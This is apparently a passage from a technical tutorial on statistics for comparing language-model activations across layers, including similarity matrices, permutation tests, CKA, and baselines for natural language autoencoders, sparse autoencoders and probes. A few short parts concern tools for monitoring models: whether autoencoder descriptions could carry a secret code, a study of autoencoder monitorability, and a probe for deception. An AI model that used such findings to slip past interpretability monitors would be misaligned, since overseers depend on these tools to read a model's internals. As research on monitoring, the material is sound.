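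A formula makes this more exact for activations with thousands of numbers, where centred lengths tend to vary less than in the toy case. Let V be the total variance at the layer, as before, and let B be the part of it that comes from the difference between the classes. For classes of equal size, B is a quarter of the squared length of the difference in means. The centred class means are then opposite vectors of squared length B, and everything else averages out across pairs:

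same-class cosine ≈ B/V

different-class cosine ≈ −B/V

gap ≈ 2B/V

So the gap measures the property's share of the variance. Suppose the class means are 2 apart, so B is 1, and the other 99 units of variance are spread evenly over 100 directions. The gap is then only 0.02. The cosines between unrelated inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so if they are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC over pairs is about 0.56. A probe along the true difference in means still has an AUROC of about 0.92. Clear blocks in the matrix therefore suggest that a simple probe will work at that layer, at least on similar inputs, but a flat matrix is weak evidence that it won't.

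The AUROC over pairs is safer than the gap for comparing layers because it depends only on the order of the cosines. A layer whose cosines all lie between 0.97 and 1.00 can still have a high AUROC, but its gap will be small.

### Why thousands of pairs are not thousands of observations

An ordinary t-test comparing same-class and different-class cosines is not appropriate because the pairs are not independent. A matrix for 100 inputs has 4,950 different pairs, and each input appears in 99 of them. An input that lies unusually far along the class direction has higher cosines with its own class and lower cosines with the other class.

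Suppose we flip the sign of the different-class cosines, so that every entry is high when the classes separate well. If a fifth of the variance among these entries comes from how typical each input is of its class, and the rest is independent noise, then the standard error of their average is about 4.5 times what the usual formula gives for 4,950 independent values. Adding inputs reduces this error, but counting more pairs among the same inputs does not.

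Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier because they build similar tables from brain recordings. Ritchie (2022) notes that a classic study of 92 images needed 4,186 values for one table, one for each pair of images. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. It redraws stimuli and subjects, not individual pairs. The same approach works for a network, by redrawing whole inputs, recomputing the gap each time, and leaving out any entry that compares an input with a copy of itself.

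### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test checks whether a gap could have arisen by chance. Keep the matrix as it is, shuffle the class labels among the inputs, and compute the gap again. Shuffling inputs rather than pairs preserves the dependence between cosines that share an input. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

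*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this formula for scores that compare two networks, shuffling which input matches which. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The test needs no further model runs because only the labels change.

Shuffles must preserve the structure of the data. With contrast pairs, each shuffle should swap the labels within a random selection of pairs, so that each pair keeps one positive and one negative. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. This restriction limits how low the p-value can go in a small data set. With three contrast pairs, there are eight ways to choose which pairs to swap, and swapping all three gives the same gap as swapping none, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.25.

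Testing every layer separately also makes false positives more likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one layer passes by luck is 81%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but a researcher who reports the best layer still has to account for the search. Gröger and colleagues do this by applying each shuffle to every layer and comparing the highest real score across layers with the highest shuffled scores. In their simulations, correcting each comparison separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

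Raw gaps vary more by chance at some layers than at others, so the most variable layer determines the threshold for all of them. Dividing each layer's gaps by the standard deviation of its shuffled gaps before taking the maximum makes the layers comparable.

### Comparing one layer with another

Each matrix so far covers one layer and has one row per input. A layer-by-layer matrix instead has one row and one column per layer, and measures how much the geometry changes with depth. There are two main kinds. The first uses the cosine between versions of the same direction from two layers. The second compares which inputs are close together at two layers, so it also works when the layers belong to different models with activations of different sizes.

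The blog post *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat* is an example of the first kind. It uses multiple-choice questions to build difference-in-means vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and short-sightedness at each layer of Llama 2 7B and its chat version. In both models and for every behaviour, the vectors changed more smoothly from layer to layer after about layer 11. The author suggests that the representation settles once the model has extracted the concept, but calls the post a rough write-up.

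There is a simpler possibility. The difference in means at a layer is a running total, like the residual stream itself. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector r times as long as the existing total, the cosine between the old total and the new one is

1 / √(1 + r²)

The cosine similarity is 0.71 when r is 1 and 0.98 when r is 0.2. As the total grows, an addition of the same size changes its direction less, so vectors from later layers can look stable while the concept's representation is still changing. Even when vectors change smoothly across layers, steering at nearby layers can have different effects. In the TOPOSTEER experiment, steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layers 21 and 23 had opposite effects.

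*Selective Steering* (2026) uses such a matrix to choose a single direction for the whole network. It picks the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the directions from all layers. This favours a direction from the largest group of similar layers, which may not be the group where the property matters most.

Low cosines between layers are also hard to interpret, because each layer transforms its input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning one layer at a time, and the vectors gave similar gains at many layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change made by an early layer's vector was nearly perpendicular to a later layer's own vector by the time it reached that layer. But the average changes the vectors caused at the end of the network had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the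 last layer's vector, whose change had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. So two vectors can look unrelated where they enter the network and still have similar effects on its output.

For the second kind, Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, studied 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and found every text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer by cosine distance between last-token activations. Their score for two layers is the average share of neighbours in common:

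overlap = (1 / kn) × Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|

where n is the number of texts, k is 10, and Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the neighbours of text i at the two layers. Unrelated layers would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, or about 0.5%.

For an article about an ice-climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. The texts had little in common, except that many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model gave none of the same neighbours as layer 10, but six of its ten matched those at layer 40 of Gemma. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depth had the most similar neighbourhoods, though the match is not perfectly even. For instance, the middle layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B correspond to a much shorter stretch of the 32-layer Mistral-7B.

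A layer that works well in one model therefore suggests a relative depth to try first in another. Testing is still necessary, because the overlap reflects everything that influences the neighbours, and the property may play only a small part. The pattern also depends on the texts. Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar neighbourhoods at all depths on web text, but much less similar ones in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following.

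Cells in a layer-by-layer matrix also depend on each other, since cells in the same row share a layer. Wolfram and Schein first used a t-test to compare cells near the diagonal with the rest, and the largest p-value for any pair of models was 8 × 10⁻⁷. When they accounted for the dependence by resampling five-by-five blocks of cells, the largest p-value rose to 4.84 × 10⁻³. Their conclusion still held, but a weaker effect might have stopped being significant.

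### Comparing whole matrices

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by building a matrix of dissimilarities among the stimuli for each system and correlating the entries of the two matrices. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method for neuroscience, where nobody knows which recording channel in a brain corresponds to which unit in a computer model. The method doesn't need that correspondence. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* compared a matrix from neurons with a matrix of distances between locations on a screen. It used a rank correlation, which it counted as significant if it exceeded 95% of the correlations from 1,000 shuffles of the location labels.

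The second table can also come from a hypothesis. For example, it can have 1 in every same-class entry and 0 in every different-class entry. Its rank correlation with a layer's similarity matrix then gives the same information as the AUROC over pairs, as long as no cosines are tied. Unlike the AUROC, the rank correlation also works for hypotheses with more than two levels, such as degrees of risk in a conversation.

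Comparisons between similarity matrices have to leave out the diagonal. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* reports simulations in which including it produced convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. For example, if two unrelated matrices for 100 inputs have 1 on the diagonal and random cosines with a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere else, their correlation with the diagonal included is about 0.5.

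Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the standard way to compare two layers' matrices in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start with two tables of dot products between centred activations, K for one layer and L for the other. With plain dot products,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating all the activations at a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change it, but stretching individual directions does. Kornblith and colleagues argue that stretching should change it, and prove that a measure unaffected by stretching cannot distinguish any two layers when each activation vector has at least as many numbers as there are inputs. Whitening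 had the same problem when it put every pair of inputs at the same distance.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested CKA on ten small image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. When matching each layer in one network to the most similar layer in another, CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation, which largely ignore stretching. In a network made eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and logistic regression probes stopped improving less than halfway through. A block of layers with high CKA may therefore need only one or two test probes, unless the property being probed takes up little of the variance. The largest principal components dominate CKA, so two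 layers can score close to 1 and still differ in how well a probe reads such a property.

Unlike the correlation above, CKA keeps the diagonal, which raises its value for unrelated data. For n inputs, two unrelated layers that each vary equally in d independent directions would have a CKA of about d/(n + d). With 200 inputs, that is 0.95 for 4,096 directions and 0.33 for 100. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, and they remove it with their shuffling test.

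They mainly applied the correction to the claim that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when one handles images and the other text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and took the best match over all layer pairs. After correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

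Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have caused this drop, because the chance level of a maximum over layers grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. When they corrected CKA at one fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend with model size had the same direction as before. They also explain that the two measures can disagree because a change that distorts all distances but preserves their order leaves every neighbour in place, yet can lower CKA. This is a reason to report corrected scores at every layer, as well as the best one, when choosing layers.

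### Picking the layers where opposite classes are least alike

Some researchers use a shortcut. They compute the average cosine between inputs of opposite classes and choose the layers where it is lowest.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to syllogisms. Models often reject a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd, such as that dolphins live in the desert. The researchers paired each argument with two abstract ones, in the style of "All A are B", one with the same validity and one with the opposite. Their score for layer l is

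sₗ = (1/N) × Σᵢ cos(aₗ(yᵢ⁺), aₗ(yᵢ⁻))

where N is the number of arguments, yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the abstract arguments with the same and the opposite validity, and aₗ is the last-token activation, without centring. They steered at several neighbouring layers where sₗ was low. Small trained networks predicted the abstract version's activation, and the model's own activation moved part of the way towards it. The table gives the layers, counted from 0, and the accuracy in English after a penalty for being swayed by plausibility.

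| Model | Selected layers | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18–22 | 50.8 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 24–29 | 72.3 | 97.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21–25 | 51.8 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24–29 | 79.4 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 13–17 | 30.2 | 96.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 20–25 | 63.9 | 97.6 |

Steering clearly worked at these layers, but Maraia and colleagues varied its strength and not the layer, so the results don't show that other layers would have done worse. They say the selected layers typically lie in the second or third quarter of the network, although layers 21 and 22 of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B are in the last quarter.

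*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to choose where to measure rather than where to steer. It computes the cosine similarity between activations on harmful and harmless prompts at every layer, then selects the 10% of layers with the lowest values, about three out of 32, for later activation comparisons. The paper justifies cosine similarity partly by arguing that it captures direction without depending on a fixed origin, and so should work whether or not the zero point of the activations is meaningful.

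This holds for cosines between difference vectors, but not for cosines between activations. In the toy case, the class means are (10, 3) and (10, 0), with a cosine of 0.96. Adding 100 to the first coordinate of every activation doesn't change the differences between inputs, but it raises the cosine between the class means to 0.9996.

The split into M, V and B shows what the raw score responds to. For classes of equal size, the average cosine between opposite classes is

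s ≈ (M − B) / (M + V)

where M is the squared length of the shared mean. The score falls when the classes move apart and B grows. It also falls when the shared mean shrinks, or when inputs start to vary more in ways unrelated to the property. Two invented layers show how this can mislead:

| | M | V | B | Raw opposite-class cosine | Centred opposite-class cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
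| Layer B | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.02 |

The rule picks layer B, although the property accounts for five times as much of the variance at layer A. Subtracting the raw opposite-class average from the raw same-class average doesn't fix this, because the difference, 2B/(M + V), is 0.02 at both layers. The shared mean still inflates the denominator. Centring the individual activations before computing cosines ranks the layers correctly. Centring the class means does not help, because with equal-sized classes their cosine is then −1 at every layer.

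The shared mean could also explain why the rule tends to choose middle layers. Ethayarajh found that random words in GPT-2 are far more alike in the last layer than in earlier ones, so a raw score would have avoided the last layer for almost any property. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing s tests for this. If the same layers still have the lowest s, the property has little to do with the choice. Nguyen and colleagues take a similar precaution in TOPOSTEER by standardising the activations at each layer before scoring it, though they steer with the raw difference in means.

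Siu and colleagues also note that Gemma-2-27B had abnormally high similarity between harmful and harmless prompts, which might make a good direction very hard to extract. But a large shared mean would produce the same high values without harming the difference in means. The random-pair cosine from the previous section could help distinguish these cases. If unrelated prompts in the same format are just as similar as harmful and harmless ones, the high values come mainly from the shared mean and don't show how far apart the two classes are.

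## Testing a score against baselines that know nothing about the individual input

Subtracting the layer's mean removes what all inputs have in common, but not what groups of inputs share. For example, two football reports have similar activations whether or not either has the property under study. A method that only detects the topic can therefore get a high cosine, and a researcher who ranks layers by such scores may choose the layer that best separates topics. To guard against this, researchers use the same metric to score a few baseline predictions that use no information about the individual input, then check how much better the real method does.

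### Four baselines

Suppose a method outputs a prediction ĥ of each activation h. Four baselines replace that prediction with something that ignores the details of the input:

- The random vector has a random direction and the length of a typical activation.
- The layer mean is the average activation m, whatever the input.
- The cluster mean is the average activation of the input's group, such as its topic.
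- The shuffled pairing keeps the method's own predictions but matches each one with the wrong input.

The averages should come from inputs outside the test set. With five inputs per topic, including the tested input in its own topic average cuts the measured squared error by a third.

How well the cluster mean does depends on how the variance V divides between topics and individual inputs. Let c be the mean of an input's cluster. Then

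h − m = (c − m) + (h − c)

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(c − m) · (h − c), which averages zero because h − c averages zero within each cluster. So

V = B + W

where B, the between-cluster variance, is the average squared length of c − m, and W, the within-cluster variance, is the average squared length of h − c. B is the same quantity that set the gap in a similarity matrix, now for any number of groups.

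The table gives each baseline's expected scores, assuming that activations have similar lengths. The numbers are for an invented layer with M = 80, B = 12 and W = 8, so V = 20. The shuffled row also assumes many topics and a method whose predictions are perfect before shuffling.

| Prediction | Cosine with the activation | Value | FVE | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0 | 0 | −1 − 2M/V | −9 |
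| Shuffled pairing | M/(M + V) | 0.80 | −1 | −1 |
| Layer mean | √(M/(M + V)) | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster mean | √((M + B)/(M + V)) | 0.96 | B/V | 0.60 |
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cluster mean reaches a cosine of 0.96 and an FVE of 0.60 using only the input's topic. Most of the cosine comes from M, which every input shares. The FVE comes entirely from differences between topics, so it would be higher on a more varied collection of texts and exactly 0 on texts about one topic.

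### Scoring within clusters

Let E be a method's average squared error. FVE divides E by V. Dividing by W instead measures how well the method tells apart inputs from the same cluster:

within-cluster FVE = 1 − E/W = 1 − (1 − FVE) × V/W

At the invented layer, V/W is 2.5, so a method with an FVE of 0.9 has a within-cluster FVE of 0.75. An FVE of 0.7 becomes 0.25, and an FVE of 0.5 becomes −0.25, which is worse than returning the topic average every time.

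Another test is retrieval, which measures how often the prediction is closer to the right activation than to any other in a pool. If the pool has 1,000 activations spread evenly over 20 topics, the cluster mean can identify the right topic but does no better than chance among its 50 activations, so it succeeds about 2% of the time, compared with 100% for a perfect method.

Very imprecise predictions can pass a retrieval test. Suppose a method returns the true activation plus random noise whose squared length is 2V. Its FVE is −1, the same as for a perfect method whose predictions have been shuffled between inputs. But two unrelated activations also differ by a squared distance of about 2V, and in many dimensions the noise rarely points from one towards the other. If noise and activations both vary evenly in 100 directions, a wrong activation is closer to the prediction than the true one only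 when the noise component towards the wrong one is more than five standard deviations above zero. The method would then pick the right activation out of 1,000 more than 99.9% of the time.

An FVE above 0 means that the prediction's errors are smaller than the spread of the activations. Success at retrieval means that the prediction contains something specific to the input, though this may be only the input's format unless the pool contains close alternatives.

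### Natural language autoencoders

The baselines matter most for methods evaluated by a single reconstruction score on varied text, such as the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA turns an activation into an English description and then turns the description back into an activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs a vector. The two models are first trained on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to about 0.3 to 0.4. They are then trained together,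 with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. The NLAs for three Claude models, each applied to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructions appear to depend on what the descriptions mean, because paraphrasing them, translating them into French or changing the order of their points lowered the FVE only slightly. If the two models had been using a secret code, these changes would probably have lowered it much more.

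Whether 0.6 to 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. NLAs scale every activation to length 1, and the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos. That gives the reward scale in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction through −2 for a perpendicular one to −4 for an opposite one. If A is the layer's random-pair cosine, the variance of the scaled activations is 1 − A, so

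FVE = 1 − 2(1 − cos) / (1 − A)

A reconstruction cosine of 0.9 therefore gives an FVE of 0.6 when A is 0.5, 0 when A is 0.8, and −3 when A is 0.95. Two layers with the same reconstruction cosine can have very different FVEs, and so can two collections of text at one layer.

The Claude NLAs were trained mostly on varied, web-like documents, so differences in topic and format probably account for much of the variance in the activations. The published scores do not include a cluster-mean baseline. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports something close to one for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens reached about 0.8. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from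 the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA, so a good part of its score could come from quoting.

Unlike the four baselines, the 12-token reconstructor uses the individual input. It has no access to the activation, so its score shows how well one can do from the text alone.

### Do the reconstructions beat an average?

A separate evaluation compared the layer mean, as a baseline, with open NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does silently. It used about 900 competition problems, roughly 600 for American middle schools and 300 for Hungarian high schools. Each model saw ten worked examples and had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers took the activation at the last token before the answer. Bazzani and Mossing use a similar maths test.

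The measure was the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average error of the reconstruction / average error of the mean direction

The mean direction is the average activation rescaled to length 1, estimated here from 100 of the problems. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU above 1 means that always predicting the mean direction would have been more accurate. Rescaling makes the average a slightly weaker baseline, with an error of 2 − 2√A instead of 1 − A, but the difference is only 5% when A is 0.81. Shuffling the predictions of a perfect method gives an error of 2 − 2A and therefore an FVU of 1 + √A, which is just below 2 when the activations are very similar.

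For Qwen, the average direction beat the NLA, even at the layer the NLA was trained on. The researchers then varied the price of a can in a single problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. Across these variants, the average direction beat the NLAs for all three models. The NLAs' errors were larger than the changes in the activation caused by varying the price.

This does not contradict the published FVE. The maths prompts share a format and final token, and the soup variants share nearly everything else as well, so each set is like one tight cluster within the variety of web text. If the web activations had a variance of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 would correspond to an error of 0.15. The same error on maths prompts with a variance of 0.1 would give an FVE of −0.5.

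Descriptions can contain information specific to the input even when their reconstructions lose to the average. A reconstructor that got every difference between inputs right but added the same large error each time would still lose. To check for this, the researchers compared the reconstructions with mismatched ones. On the full set of problems, the matched reconstructions did better than the mismatched ones for all three NLAs, so the NLAs were not ignoring the differences between problems. On the soup variants, Gemma's NLA clearly picked up the price, Qwen's showed no sign of doing so, and Llama's fell in between. The researchers still consider NLAs one of the most promising methods for interpreting models, and think that lowering the reconstruction error might help NLAs track detailed reasoning better.

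Another baseline used the problem but not the activation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each problem statement, along with ten examples to imitate, and invented a description in the style of the NLA. A single invented description was usually worse than the real one, but the best of ten matched its reconstruction error. Picking the best of ten requires the true activation, which helps the invented descriptions somewhat. Even so, the reconstruction score cannot rule out that an NLA guesses the problem and then fills in plausible reasoning.

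### One verbaliser on every layer

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. An independent reproduction therefore tested whether one NLA could work on every layer of a network. It trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and ran it, without retraining, on activations from all 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The test used 2,000 texts from web pages, Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit.

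Both baselines went through the same pipeline. For the random baseline, the verbaliser described a vector of random noise, and the reconstructor worked from that description. For the shuffled baseline, the reconstructor worked from a description of one text, and the author compared its output with the activation for a different text.

The NLA beat the random baseline at every layer and the shuffled baseline at all but layers 0, 1 and 27. At those three layers, the result may show only that a description of a real activation leads to the right general region. At the other 25 layers, the descriptions also contained something about the particular text. From layer 10 to layer 25, the cosine stayed above 0.50 and the FVE above 0. The right activation ranked among the ten closest of 500 more than 40% of the time, against 2% by chance.

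However, the mix of texts made the shuffled baseline fairly easy to beat. Most mismatched pairs came from different sources, so recognising computer code or a medical abstract would have been enough to beat it. The retrieval score is more convincing, because if the 500 candidates came equally from the five sources, a prediction based only on the source would put the right one in its top ten about 10% of the time, well below 40%. Shuffling within each source would have directly tested whether the predictions captured more than the source.

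The scores peaked at layer 20, the layer the NLA was trained on, so the curve over layers mainly shows how closely other layers resemble layer 20. Rescaling the activations to layer 20's typical length hardly changed the curve. A poor score at layer 27 is therefore not a reason to avoid probing there.

### Subtracting the floor

The shuffled baseline also gives a simple correction for the cosine:

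corrected cosine = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between predictions and mismatched activations. The result is 0 for predictions that are no better than mismatched ones and 1 for perfect ones. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses this score and reports 0.84 for a released NLA that reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

The correction removes the shared mean but leaves the topic in. At the invented layer, the cluster-mean prediction has a cosine of 0.96 with the right activations and about 0.83 with activations from other topics, so its corrected cosine is

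(0.959 − 0.834) / (1 − 0.834) = 0.75

The floor from mismatched activations within the same topic is also 0.96, so the corrected score is 0. Comparing the two versions shows how much of a method's score comes from the topic.

Dingeto's further tests suggest that the released NLA's score of 0.84 comes largely from such general content. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score mostly intact, but hiding the content words made it collapse. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the specific claims, a figure Dingeto calls a lower bound.

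The choice of competitors affects retrieval just as much. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained a similar pair of models on Qwen3-8B. The reconstructions had a cosine of only about 0.8 with the originals, yet the closest of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. A language model that read the descriptions could barely tell which language a text was in (50.7% accuracy), while a linear probe on the same activations reached 99.5%. The verbaliser had seen only English text in training, and adding other languages raised the accuracy from descriptions to 78.5%. So descriptions can be specific enough to identify an activation and still leave out a property that a linear probe reads almost perfectly.

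Picking out the correct description is much harder when the alternatives closely resemble it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA's reconstructor ranked an activation's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but above versions of that description with one false detail only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

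### K-means as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

Researchers without topic labels can find clusters with k-means, which divides the activations into k groups so that each activation is as close as possible to its group's mean, or centroid. Replacing every activation with its centroid gives a cluster-mean baseline whose FVE is B/V.

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, used it to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large set of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. A high FVE seems to suggest that activations really are built from such directions, but Heimersheim wondered whether the data might simply fall into clusters. The test used a million tokens of web text and two layers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. These are the corrected values of k-means' FVE:

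| Layer | 4,096 clusters | 16,384 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.751 |

K-means did about as well as a basic SAE but worse than stronger SAEs, which often score above 0.90. Heimersheim describes this as a weekend experiment and doesn't treat the result as evidence for or against SAEs. In a reply, another researcher reported a similar gap on GPT-2, with about 0.87 for k-means and 0.95 for an SAE that used 32 directions per activation.

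The first version of the comparison made k-means look much stronger, as good as any SAE that used fewer than about 100 directions per activation. A baseline is only useful if it is scored with the same formula as the method, and Heimersheim traced most of the error to two definitions of explained variance. The standard definition, which is also the FVE used here, divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean and subtracts the result from 1. The SAE benchmark calculates that ratio separately for each activation and then averages the ratios, which gives more weight to activations near the mean. If two activations have squared distances of 1 and 9 from the mean and squared errors of 0.5 and 0.9, the standard definition gives 1 − 1.4/10 = 0.86, while the benchmark's gives 1 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.70.

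The table also helps in choosing layers. An SAE with an FVE of 0.88 at both layers would barely beat k-means at layer 3 but would beat it by a wide margin at layer 4. Raw FVE alone would not show this difference.

Centroids also need centring before their cosines are computed, because every centroid includes the layer mean. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m and found an average cosine of 0.362 between centroids, which fell to 0.002 after centring. For DINOv2, a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. As with activations, values near zero after centring show only that the centring worked.

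Researchers often judge how reliable an SAE is by training it twice and comparing the two sets of learned directions by cosine. Uncentred cosines can mislead in this test because directions that start at uncentred centroids and stay near them will agree whatever the SAE learned. Brzozowski and Chung found a more basic problem with the archetypal SAE, a design that had seemed unusually consistent. Both training runs had started from identical centroids, so they agreed perfectly before any training. When the runs started from different random points, the archetypal SAE ended up less consistent than an ordinary one, with a distance between runs of about 0.35 compared with 0.17. The agreement before training would have been the right baseline.

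### Probes that detect the topic

A probe can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants to detect deception, and 90% of the deceptive examples are about money but only 10% of the honest ones are. A classifier that flags every text about money is 90% accurate and has an AUROC of 0.90, although it has learned nothing about deception. If the data are split randomly, topic and label are correlated to about the same degree in the training and test sets, so the problem doesn't show up in the test score. A sweep over layers then favours the layer where the topic of money is easiest to detect.

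The simplest check is to calculate the AUROC of a baseline that predicts the label from the topic alone. If the probe scores 0.92 and this baseline scores 0.90, the probe adds little to what the topic already predicts. With contrast pairs, the baseline scores 0.5 because every topic has one example of each class.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They defined

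selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Measuring selectivity changed which layer of ELMo, an early language model, looked better. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second layer's probes were substantially more selective. The first layer's small advantage may therefore reflect how easily probes can recognise individual words there.

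For properties of whole texts, the researcher can give each topic a random label and train a probe to predict it at every layer, using the usual random split. If the probe at some layer scores 0.95 on the random labels and 0.96 on the real property, the second score is little evidence that the layer represents the property. Shuffling labels input by input is a weaker test because it breaks the link between topic and label that the probe might be exploiting. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores about 0.5 on new inputs, however well it can recognise topics.

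Grouped splits prevent a probe from scoring well by memorising which topics go with which label. The researcher keeps whole topics out of the training data and tests only on the held-out topics. With 20 topics and five rounds, each round trains on 16 topics and tests on the other four. A probe that has memorised topic labels can't use them on new topics, and its score on the random-label control task falls to about 0.5.

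Three details matter in a grouped split. The groups should match the shortcut the probe might use, so if all deceptive examples come from one template or website, the split should hold out templates or websites. The layer should be chosen using only the training topics, because choosing it by its score on the held-out topics makes them part of training. Uncertainty depends more on the number of topics than on the number of texts. A thousand texts about four topics provide only four tests of whether the probe generalizes to a new topic, so a bootstrap should resample topics rather than texts.

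The drop in score from a random split to a grouped one also differs between layers. If layer 12 scores 0.97 on the random split and 0.71 on new topics, while layer 18 scores 0.93 and 0.88, layer 18 is the safer choice for a probe that has to handle new topics.

### Cluster normalisation for probes without labels

Topics and other distractions are an even bigger problem for probes that train without labels, because nothing tells them which property to look for. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question and fills in both possible answers. It then looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite scores. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to each version being true, training minimises

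(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that detects truth can make both terms small, but so can a probe that detects any other feature that differs clearly between the two versions.

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The prompts asked whether a film review was positive or negative. Half ended with one random word, such as "banana", and half with another, such as "shed". On Mistral-7B, CCS learned to detect which random word was present. It classified the reviews with an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression trained with labels.

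The random word is the same in both versions of a prompt, so subtracting one version from the other ought to remove it. Laurito and colleagues suggest that it survives because the model represents some combinations of features as directions of their own, such as "banana" together with the answer "positive". Let Δ₁ be the effect of such combinations on the difference vectors for banana prompts, and Δ₂ the same for shed prompts. Subtracting the overall mean leaves

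½(Δ₁ − Δ₂) for banana prompts and −½(Δ₁ − Δ₂) for shed prompts

This splits the data neatly in two, as truth does, and the probe finds whichever split is larger.

Cluster normalisation removes the unwanted split in three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two versions of each prompt. This largely cancels the difference between the answers, including which one is true, and keeps what the versions share, such as the random word.
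2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for the versions that say "positive" and those that say "negative".
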